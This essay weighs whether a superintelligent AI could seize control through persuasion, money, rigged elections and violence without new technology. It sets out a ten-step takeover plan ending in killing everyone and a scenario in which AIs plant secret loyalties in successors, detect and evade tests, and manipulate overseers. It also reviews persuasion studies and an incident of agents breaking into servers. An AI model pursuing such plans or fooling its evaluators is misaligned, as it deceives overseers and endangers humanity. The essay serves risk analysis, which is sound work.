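# Could a superintelligent AI take over the world by manipulation, rigged elections and violence alone?

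## What does it mean to take over the world "without magic"?

An AI would take over the world "without magic" if it used only known technology and methods that humans have used and can understand. Taking over means gaining enough control over governments, armed force and infrastructure that humans can no longer overrule it. A small community of researchers and writers has treated this as a practical risk since the 2000s, but much of their early work gave the AI a technology nobody has built, usually self-replicating machines the size of molecules. Another argument needs no such inventions. Humans have taken over countries with money, persuasion, deception, rigged elections and violence, and on this view an AI that was better than any human at planning and handling people could get further with the same tools.

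### Superintelligence, misalignment, takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Those domains include bargaining, flattery and judging the mood of a group as well as mathematics. A program that beat everyone at chess and chemistry but could not tell when a senator was lying would not meet the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer whose scenarios started the argument about magic, doesn't much like the word and writes of "cognitive power" instead. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he complained that most people take "superintelligence" to mean something like a very long university education, and so cannot see why it would be dangerous.

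An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with or without malice. An AI that pursues almost any goal strongly enough has a use for money, computers and freedom from interference, and people who might switch it off are in its way.

Takeover and human extinction are separate outcomes, though discussions often conflate them. An AI could govern through human officials for decades and leave nearly everyone alive, perhaps even comfortable, and a human cult could kill everyone with an engineered plague without any AI being in charge. The two are connected because if humanity cannot overrule an AI, it also cannot stop the AI from doing something lethal later. Bostrom calls that position a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival or coalition can stop its holder. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who set out the restricted scenario in 2023, put the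 killing at the end of his imagined plan, after the AI already had control. He thinks it makes little difference by then whether one percent of humanity survives in bunkers, since the survivors could never win the world back. Whether an AI could get control is a narrower question, which can be answered without knowing what the AI would do next.

### From mail-order proteins to rigged elections

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligence that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, and gets a stranger to mix the vials that come back, by payment or trickery. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones, until the AI can manufacture things at the atomic scale.

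Yudkowsky guessed that the whole sequence might take about a week, though a mind smarter than his own might well find something quicker. When he retold the story in *AGI Ruin*, he called it a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. His more general claim is that a powerful enough mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world will not find it hard to stop depending on human infrastructure. Nanotechnology was his usual example of how.

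Nanotechnology put some readers off as an example. In 2013 a materials scientist posted *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI") on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place. The post argued that moving individual atoms means overcoming steep energy barriers, and that the equations describing the process become extremely hard to solve as particles are added. Building things that way might be like trying to make chosen Lego structures by shaking a large bin of bricks blindfolded. The post allowed that a superhuman intellect might manage it, but questioned whether a lack of intelligence was the only obstacle. It also pointed out that a future with both superintelligence and nanotechnology cannot be more likely than a future with superintelligence, so adding nanotechnology makes the story less probable even as it makes it more vivid.

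This debate grew from a claim in the same post. Its author was "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by "less magical means", and listed manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. According to the post, the AI would need to be only marginally more clever and motivated than a typical human leader. Apart from a comparison with how computers beat people at chess, the post offers no argument for these claims. One reader replied that an AI could hypothetically use such methods, just as it could paint the Moon yellow, but that neither seemed likely.

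A year later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), which asked what an AI might do if it could not solve protein folding and had no laboratory to contact. MIRI wanted plausible ways for an AI to get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources, using only technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years. It said it wanted concrete takeover scenarios because they would help with preparation and would probably also motivate people better than abstract arguments do.

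The replies included a hugely profitable company, a chain of computer break-ins, and an AI whose free advice is so good that anyone who ignores it falls behind. Some readers thought the exercise worthless. One called it a request for scary stories. Another wrote a version set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, no human clerk can compete, and it ends up handling the accounts of every large company and ruling the world. The 1920 story is a better objection than it looks, because cheap calculation did arrive and everybody got it. A takeover story is circular if it gives future technology only to the AI. The restricted version avoids that mistake by limiting the AI to known technology, so it has to win by making better use of tools that its opponents also have.

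What counts as magic also changes over time. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of folded proteins without a planet-sized computer. He said he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

### Hitler as a lower bound

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) that a superintelligence could take over by social means. He saw no reason to expect an AI to be brilliant with machines but hopeless with people, as it is often pictured. Persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, but a mind far beyond ours could presumably acquire both. Some very persuasive humans have done enormous damage. In Alexander's telling, Hitler used oratory and a feel for his listeners' darkest prejudices to take over a continent. A superintelligent persuader would be far more skilled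 than Hitler, so one should expect it to achieve at least as much.

Alexander also gave a lower bound for programmers, using the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who turned a design posted to an internet forum into a fortune of billions. This is arguably the closer precedent for a machine, because hardly anyone knows who Nakamoto is.

Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site Idle Words, attacks the idea of general superiority behind such arguments. According to the summary in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he argued that intelligence is not a single dial that one can turn up, since Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. If this means that brilliance in physics does not bring social skill, it is true, but Bostrom's definition already requires both,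 so the remaining doubt is whether anyone will ever build such a thing. If it means that some creatures cannot be talked into some things, the objection holds under any definition, because greater intelligence would not remove that limit. Defenders of the restricted scenario would answer, roughly, that Hawking could have paid somebody to pick the cat up.

James Fodor argued in *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* (2022) that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won their followers through personal presence, oratory and a record of accomplishment. He thought it much less clear how an AI that communicates by text or video would inspire the same loyalty. He also objected that writers tend to define the AI as socially skilled without explaining how it would become so. Humans learn social skills over years of contact with each other, and many intelligent people never become good at them.

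The lower bound also seems to me weaker than Alexander made it sound, because it is a bound on skill and the conclusion needs a bound on results. Hitler had a body, a nationality, a defeated country and a depression to work with, and many other talented demagogues got nowhere. His rise does show that a person can talk their way to the top of a modern state, while nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's nanofactory is physically possible.

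### The rules of the restricted question

Mowshowitz turned this intuition into a thought experiment in 2023, for a series of polls on Twitter. He wanted to find out where people's real objections lay, so he gave up everything that a sceptic might call cheating:

- The AI cannot improve itself. It may copy itself and buy more computing power, but it never gets smarter.
- It has no fundamentally new technology. Nanotechnology, synthetic biology and new chip designs are all out, though ordinary human research carries on and the AI may benefit from it.
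- It has no mind control, which rules out signals that hijack the brain and undetectable new forms of brainwashing. (Alexander had floated a hypnotic pattern of buzzes and hums, and admitted that it sounded silly.)
- Its core plan has to be one that a human could have thought of and can follow, and a simple one at that.

These rules still allow the AI to run orders of magnitude faster than a person, have every skill that anyone has displayed on the internet, and work as thousands of copies of itself. A reader could reasonably object that perfect teamwork among thousands of copies is about as magical as a nanofactory, and the rules do not address this objection.

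They also assume that the AI exists, that it acts as an agent (it forms plans and carries them out on its own), that it is already loose on the internet, and that it wants power or, in Mowshowitz's version, wants everyone dead. People dispute all of these premises. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection gave humans their drive to dominate and that an AI need not share it. The usual reply is that power is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI could seek it without any such drive. The premise that the AI is loose on the internet seems less far-fetched than it did in 2023. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents unexpectedly got online and broke into another company's servers. Those agents were not superintelligent, and the episode gives little evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to rule.

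Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that many people dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks this is a mistake, since the deeper problem is the power that such systems would confer, whoever ends up using it. Someone who rejects Mowshowitz's premises can still worry about that power, though this is a different worry from takeover by an AI.

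### Why give up the nanomachines?

An argument that depends on nanotechnology fails if nanotechnology is impossible or merely slow to develop, and the research so far is not encouraging. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reviews that research and takes its title from Yudkowsky's phrase for the machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which set out in the early 2000s to build a molecular assembler, had hoped to finish three of its four stages by 2023. As far as titotal could tell, every paper on its publication list was theoretical or computational. The project was short of money, so its record shows that an assembler is hard to build, not that it is impossible. The critic Émile Torres has cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk, but if the restricted argument works, Torres could be right about the bacteria and still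 be wrong to dismiss the risk of takeover. If the restricted argument fails, an AI with new technology might still succeed.

Changing the mechanism invites suspicion. One of titotal's readers compared it to a passenger who insists that the boilers will explode and sink the ship, then, once an engineer has cleared the boilers, says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may be right, but everyone should trust the prediction a little less. Another reader replied that the theory had always been sabotage, and that exploding the boilers was only one way to do it. The dates partly support the second reader, since *For FAI* proposed elections and manipulation ten years before titotal's review. But people chose the nanotechnology story because they thought it was an especially clear case, so finding it doubtful should reduce confidence, though a small reduction seems about right.

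Another advantage of the restricted version is that evidence can bear on it, because researchers can measure or look up persuasion, fraud, election interference and coups. Cegłowski complained that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", which is fair for machines that nobody knows how to build but much less true of these methods. The social route has also become a stock scenario. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* presents one such story as one of many possible paths, and links it to a list of dangerous capabilities that an AI would need first.

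Mowshowitz had misgivings about the exercise. He expected a real superintelligence to break every rule on his list, and he feared that if he showed how little an AI would need, people would think it had nothing more. They would then treat the scenario like an underdog film in which the human resistance has a chance. This concern doesn't weaken the argument, since an AI that could win under the rules could also win without them. But it does mean that a plan that obeys the rules shows the least such an AI could do and is a poor forecast of what it would do. Mowshowitz conceded that the exercise was perhaps "somewhat dishonest and rather foolish", but went ahead because he hoped the result would be convincing.

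## How is the takeover supposed to work, step by step?

Mowshowitz's plan starts with an AI that is loose on the internet, owns nothing and has to buy its way to power. Other writers start with an AI that already works inside a powerful company and governs through the person in charge. Mowshowitz's reasoning is easier to check because he has to explain how the AI makes each gain.

### From a bank account to the power grid

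Mowshowitz's deliberately simple plan has ten steps:

1. Acquire resources, above all money.
2. Get people to do things, for pay or for other reasons.
3. Use those people to get things done in the physical world.
4. Prevent any rival superintelligence from coming into existence.
5. Build up more power.
6. Repeat the first five steps as often as necessary.
7. Survive discovery, because people do not respond by shutting down the internet and banning computers.
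8. Have its human allies take control.
9. Automate the infrastructure.
10. Kill everyone.

The AI has taken over by the ninth step at the latest. Control of the government may not be enough, since the people who run the power stations could still walk out, and automation removes that threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent systems would pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. Mowshowitz's account doesn't require that speed, because he thinks it hardly matters how long the rest takes once no rival can appear. The tenth step is what a hostile AI would do after winning. The seventh is a prediction about people, and many of those Mowshowitz has argued with think that discovery would end the plan.

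The sixth step drives the rest. If the AI earns some money from freelance programming, it can hire people to do what a program cannot, such as rent offices, sign contracts and carry equipment. A company with offices and staff can win bigger contracts and rent more computers, which run more copies of the AI. It can also employ lobbyists, and friendly officials can send it more business. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, lists seven ways an AI could gain power and notes that success at one, such as deceiving people, makes the others easier. Mowshowitz rules out two of the seven, new technology and self-improvement, but he lets the AI buy more computers. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, adds that a superintelligence could chain such methods together and use many at once.

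Compounding makes a small start less of a handicap. An AI that doubled its money twice a year would turn one million dollars into a billion in five years. Human fortunes compound too, but no family has come to own the world. Mowshowitz thinks this is because powerful people run into human limits. They die, they can be in only one place at a time, and they are good at only a few things. He accepts that power provokes resistance, but thinks more people work with the powerful than against them.

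He is less sure why humans don't grab power more often, since the modern world looks easy to exploit to him. He suggests that plots are hard to carry out, accomplices are hard to coordinate, failure brings retaliation, and most people wouldn't enjoy ruling anyway. One of his readers replied that a theory that can't explain why power grabs are so rare has a giant hole in the middle, and admitted that their own theory had the same hole. This is a serious problem for the plan. Either human plotters lack something that an AI would have, or money and influence give less control than they seem to from outside. The plan works only if the first explanation is right.

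Mowshowitz polled his Twitter followers on each step, asking them to assume that the earlier steps had worked. On the whole plan, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured to succeed and 49.1% thought it was not. The rest chose an option for people who only wanted to see the results. The fourth step, stopping rival superintelligences from existing, drew the most objections, with 43.7% thinking the AI would probably manage it and 48.6% thinking it would not. Mowshowitz agrees that the plan depends on this step, since rivals could fight back on equal terms.

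The voters do not seem to have accepted the premises Mowshowitz gave them. Largely the same 30% rejected every step from the sixth to the tenth. About a third expected humanity to survive even an AI that already controlled the future, had unlimited resources and wanted everyone gone. Mowshowitz took this to mean that many voters rejected the premise and didn't believe an AI could do much on its own. The voters were also self-selected followers of a writer on AI, and he said the sample reveals little about what the average person thinks. The polls are better for comparing one step with another than for measuring how many people think the plan would work.

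### What would an AI have that human plotters lack?

Most of the advantages Mowshowitz gives the AI come from its being software, and they would help even an AI no smarter than a very capable person.

Speed is one of them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a powerful AI could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, it would do a year's work in less than four days. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That ratio is a poor guide to how fast an AI could act in politics. Amodei warns that the response time of the physical world may hold an AI back, and politics is slow to respond. An official may take a week to answer a letter, however quickly the AI wrote it, and elections happen only every few years.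 Speed would mainly help the AI prepare. It could read every report and plan for every likely reply before its opponents had arranged a meeting.

According to Amodei, the computers that train such a model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each able to work on a separate task. Human conspirators get frightened or greedy, or decide that they should be in charge. Copies of one AI would presumably want the same thing, and a copy might not mind being deleted if the others carried on. They could cooperate if they all wanted the same company to rule the world, for example, but they would be rivals if each wanted to be in charge itself.

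Mowshowitz expects "functional decision theory" to solve this. An agent that follows the theory chooses as if it were deciding for every copy that reasons the same way, so it won't betray another copy, because it would expect that copy to do the same. Real AIs may not reason like that. If they don't, his fallback is that even a single copy, running fast enough, could do the work of hundreds or thousands of managers at the top of an otherwise ordinary human organisation.

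The millions of copies Amodei describes would run on the developer's own computers. An AI that had escaped onto the internet would have to rent or steal its hardware, so it would probably start with far fewer copies.

An AI doesn't sleep, grow old or have children to look after, so it could pursue power more steadily than a person. One of Mowshowitz's readers described how much of an ambitious person's day goes on cooking, exercise, paperwork and illness, and how tempting it is to start spending a fortune instead of building it further. But a critic who commented on the list from 80,000 Hours argued that if an AI gathers power slowly, other AIs with other goals will have time to appear. Developers also replace their models frequently, so an AI may not be in use for long.

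An AI's breadth of skill is probably its most believable advantage. An AI with the skills of a lawyer, an accountant, a hacker and a speechwriter doesn't have to tell anyone about its plan, while a human plotter who needs those skills has to recruit four people, any of whom might go to the police.

### Ruling through a front man

An AI inside a leading company would have hardware, money and access to officials from the first day. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), by the mathematician Alex Kastner, follows such an AI year by year. Kastner borrows the setting of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which the fictional company OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AIs, the later ones named Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5.

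The story has four main assumptions. Developers learn in time how to give AIs the goals they intend. Checking what goals an AI actually has remains difficult, so nobody catches the plot. One company in one country has a commanding lead of three to six months over its American rivals. The head of that company wants power badly enough to take it when he gets the chance.

In July 2027, OpenBrain's CEO fears that the government is about to push him aside. He asks a private copy of Agent-3, which never refuses a request and keeps no logs, whether he could give the company's AIs a secret loyalty, so that they would serve him while appearing to serve everyone. In August he uses a hunt for spies as a pretext to weaken the company's internal monitoring, and copies of Agent-3 corrupt the training of its successor, Agent-4. Agent-4 seems to follow the company's published rules, but its real aim is to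 advance the CEO's interests.

The government steps in slightly too late. It sets up an oversight committee and takes away the CEO's special access, but the committee depends on Agent-4 for advice. When some members consider grabbing power, Agent-4 exaggerates the risks until they drop the idea. Agent-4 then makes Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Early in 2028, the committee and Agent-5 persuade the government to merge all American projects into one to help win the race with China. The heads of the rival companies demand to inspect Agent-5, but it can detect when it is being tested, so the tests find nothing. The heads remain suspicious, but they are also envious, so their suspicions look like envy.

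By the end of 2028, Agent-5 advises nearly everyone with ambitions and runs, or writes the code for, most social media sites. It gives the CEO and his allies better advice than it gives others, sabotages his rivals at a few decisive moments, and promotes flattering stories about him. A politician close to the CEO wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until he holds the real power and the president is a figurehead. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him first, and the two presidents shake hands afterwards. The public jokes about his dominance at first and gradually comes to accept it.

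The AI here skips most of the early work in the ten-step plan, because OpenBrain already has the money and the staff. It gets rid of rival American projects through government action, so nobody has to die. Even secret loyalty may be unnecessary. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report Kastner drew on, warns that a CEO or an official could demand exclusive access to the best systems on grounds of security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person would then have millions of superintelligent AIs to help them seize power.

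Kastner's story still relies on some magic, since each AI builds a smarter successor, which Mowshowitz's rules forbid, and Agent-5 is far better at politics than any human. In reply to readers, Kastner tentatively suggested that top human skill might be enough if the AI also knew what every player wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. It also helps that the CEO starts with power and prestige. With luck and political skill, he might have risen some way without the AI. Kastner dropped a military coup from an earlier draft after deciding that an AI able to overpower the army with robots could probably take power in a less heavy-handed way.

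One critic on LessWrong doubted that slightly biased feeds and slightly worse advice for rivals could do so much. Because many people push hard for power at once, the critic guessed that subtle manipulation could raise the CEO's odds by a factor of ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The critic thought TikTok had comparable influence over what people watched, yet could never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. Stronger manipulation would work better, but the losers would notice it. The critic conceded that an AI as politically gifted as Agent-5 would probably succeed. The remaining disagreement is about an AI with the political skill of the best humans, and nobody has observed such an AI at work on the scale of a whole country.

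If the AI obeys the CEO, the result is a human dictatorship rather than an AI takeover. But the AI Futures Project remarks that events would look "basically identical from the outside" if the AI were exploiting the CEO and planned to turn on him later. The president would then be a front man for the CEO, who would unknowingly be a front man for the AI. The CEO would have no good way to find out, because nobody in this story can inspect an AI's goals.

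The darker version, in which Agent-5 is misaligned, also needs one fewer assumption. The original, human version assumes that developers cannot tell what an AI wants but can reliably make it want what they intend. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension, and the darker version needs only the first. The group puts the chance of the human version at 2% to 20% if no AI takes over first. It thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent that version by monitoring everyone at the company, including the CEO, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

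### Are ten steps too many?

A sceptic can accept that every step in such a story is possible and still say that too many things have to go right. If the plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). That falls to about 11% if each step has an 80% chance, and to about 0.1% if each has a 50% chance.

The multiplication is correct, but independence is a strong assumption, and a famous forecast shows how it can mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. Trump won, and Silver published a long post-mortem, as Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune*. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) examined the forecast when Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method gave him a 25% chance of passing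 the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump's win alone cannot prove the method wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap at the fourth stage is better evidence, because by then Trump's victories had shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the probability given to each step must assume that the earlier steps have already worked. For step five, that means imagining a world where steps one to four have succeeded, which may be very different from the world people expect. He adds that people forget alternative routes and shy away from probabilities like 98%. A sceptic can therefore make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

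An invented example shows how much the conditional numbers matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the world is easy for a power-seeking AI, so that every step has a probability of 0.99. There is a 60% chance that the world is hard, and then every step has a probability of 0.5. In the easy world, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time, and in the hard world about 0.1% of the time. Overall:

0.4 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

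If we ignore the two worlds and raise the average chance of a single step, 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.696, to the tenth power, we get less than 3%. Keeping the worlds separate gives an answer more than thirteen times as high, from the same beliefs about each step.

The difference arises because each success makes it more likely that the AI is in the easy world. The first step has a 70% chance of working. If it does, the probability of the easy world rises from 40% to 57%, so the second step has a 78% chance, the third 85%, the fourth 91% and the tenth almost 99%. Multiplying all ten chances gives 36% again. The Twitter votes showed a somewhat similar pattern, because most of those who rejected the whole plan objected to at least half of its steps.

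However, correlation doesn't make the plan likely. The answer in the example can't be much higher than the chance that the world is easy, set at 40%, which is a made-up number. Anyone who puts that chance at 5% will get an answer a little under 5%.

The steps also differ in how necessary they are and how often the AI can retry them. An AI in OpenBrain's position hardly needs the first three. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a superintelligence could survive an attempted shutdown. The AI could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or gain bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information.

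Early failures are also easier to recover from. If a business venture has a 50% chance of success, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds. An attempt to seize a government is harder to repeat. The critic of 80,000 Hours argued that knowledge comes from testing, that nobody has test data on subjugating all of humanity, and that an AI would therefore make mistakes, probably fatal ones. If that is right, the last steps are all hard for the same reason, so an AI that lacks the knowledge for one would probably lack it for the others.

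Listing alternative routes to power can make a takeover look more likely than it is. If ten routes are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. But if all ten depend on the AI winning people over, they will tend to fail together, and the true figure could be close to 10%.

Yudkowsky advises against estimating by stages, and his worst example was a set of estimates by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which is freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each number conditional on the earlier ones and had explained this in a footnote. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and fully adjust to them. But he defended the method because businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will get through every stage to a sale, and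 it works much better than one overall guess. Kaufman is right about businesses, but they can count how many people drop out at each stage. Nobody has watched a superintelligence attempt any of the ten steps, so splitting up the plan is a poor way to arrive at a probability, though it does help show where people disagree.

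## How well can AI persuade people, and how far could that go?

Mowshowitz's plan and Kastner's story both depend on persuasion. Nobody can test how well a superintelligence would persuade people, but researchers have tested existing AI models on many thousands of people. The models already persuade people better than expert humans do in short text conversations, but the one large test so far of ordinary use found hardly any effect.

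### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to compare AI models with human persuaders. The models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They preregistered all four experiments, recording their methods and planned analyses before collecting any data.

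In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with either a person or one of several commercial AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. The person or model argued for the position, and participants then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The scores below are the difference, in percentage points, in average agreement between the people who had a persuasive conversation and the control group.

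| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI models themselves shifted opinion by about 13 points.

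All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held some 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Even the best of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments achieved an estimated shift of only 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI.

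For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used about 50% more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by only an estimated 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

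Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed had a much bigger effect and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI had written 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken a minute and a half.

Participants give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, so the fourth experiment used money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference of almost 15 pence is large for a £1 bonus, but people probably give away a pound they have just received more easily than their savings.

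### Why did the AI win?

The best explanation is that the AI supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the slowed-down AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of its empathy and of their own enjoyment fell only about half as much.

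Some of the human disadvantage came from the study's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign office with prepared answers might do better.

If AI is persuasive because it makes many claims, adding more may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added roughly four points. But six replies of 294 words each already take an ordinary reader about seven minutes, half the length of a typical conversation. Tripling that text would push the reading time past 20 minutes, and most people would presumably give up. An AI could fit more claims into each sentence, up to a point.

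How persuasive a superintelligence could be depends on why extra claims work, and we can't tell that from the experiments. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or only one or two arguments may work on each person, and a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to hit one of them. In that case, an AI that understood its listener well enough could choose the right argument from the start.

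There is little evidence so far that tailoring arguments to individuals makes them much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models information about the people they were talking to, such as their age, their politics and their reasons for their current view. This increased persuasion by less than half a point. An assistant that had read someone's email for five years would know much more about them, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from deeper knowledge.

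### Would a bigger model be more persuasive?

Bigger models seem to persuade better, but persuasiveness rises slowly with size. The 2025 experiments compared 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, another ten points would take about two million times as much computing power.

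Extra training on top of the basic model had a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small model that anyone can download went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. They estimated that a model with every advantage they had tested would shift opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly a third of its claims would be inaccurate.

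Other studies of model size found similar results or were too small to help. Bocconi University described a 2025 experiment in which nearly 26,000 Americans read single messages of about 200 words, written by 24 models. The messages shifted opinion by 5.8 points on average, about as much as human writing did, and size stopped mattering once a model could write a coherent argument on the right topic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between families of models, but with only three to five studies per family, it could easily have missed one. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were more persuasive, but their audience was another AI model.

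None of this supports predicting that AI models will become overwhelmingly persuasive just by getting larger. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that AI will far exceed human persuaders within our lifetimes. That could still happen if developers find much better ways to train models for persuasion, or if general intelligence starts to help in a way it hasn't so far.

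### How long do changed minds stay changed?

Most of the effect wears off within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donors gave no more than anyone else when they received a second pound about four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

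More of the persuasive effect lasts over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, reports that a conversation with an AI made people more willing to admit they might be wrong, and that this change had not faded after two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found altered moral judgments after a similar interval, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up.

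Whether this fading would hinder a takeover depends on what the AI wants from the person. Someone only has to stay persuaded for a few hours to cast a vote, sign a document or hand over a password, but an ally in the defence ministry has to stay persuaded for years, so the AI would need to keep talking to them.

### Will people listen at all?

Chatbots have also shifted voters' preferences in experiments, but in nearly all of these studies researchers paid participants to sit through the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users haven't asked for an argument. They built their own chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to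 everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

After eight weeks of hints, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In an imaginary referendum on basic income, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of hints by about one.

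Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page, 40% of the users in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. But users who gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, so the lack of openings is not the whole explanation. Velez and colleagues suspect that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users in the stealth group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

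This is the closest anyone has come to testing Agent-5's quiet steering in Kastner's story, and it is evidence against that part of the story. But it is only one test on one issue, using deliberately restrained instructions and models not trained to persuade. Agent-5 would also have advised people on the decisions they cared about most, so it would not have had to wait for a chance to bring up politics.

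### The sceptical case

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier would probably not be surprised by that result. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argued that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, just as animals in dark caves can lose their sight. Humans depend on what others tell them far more than any other ape does, so they must be fairly good at rejecting claims that are false or self-serving. Mercier calls this "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments and consider who is speaking. If they can't tell whether to trust something, they usually keep the view they had.

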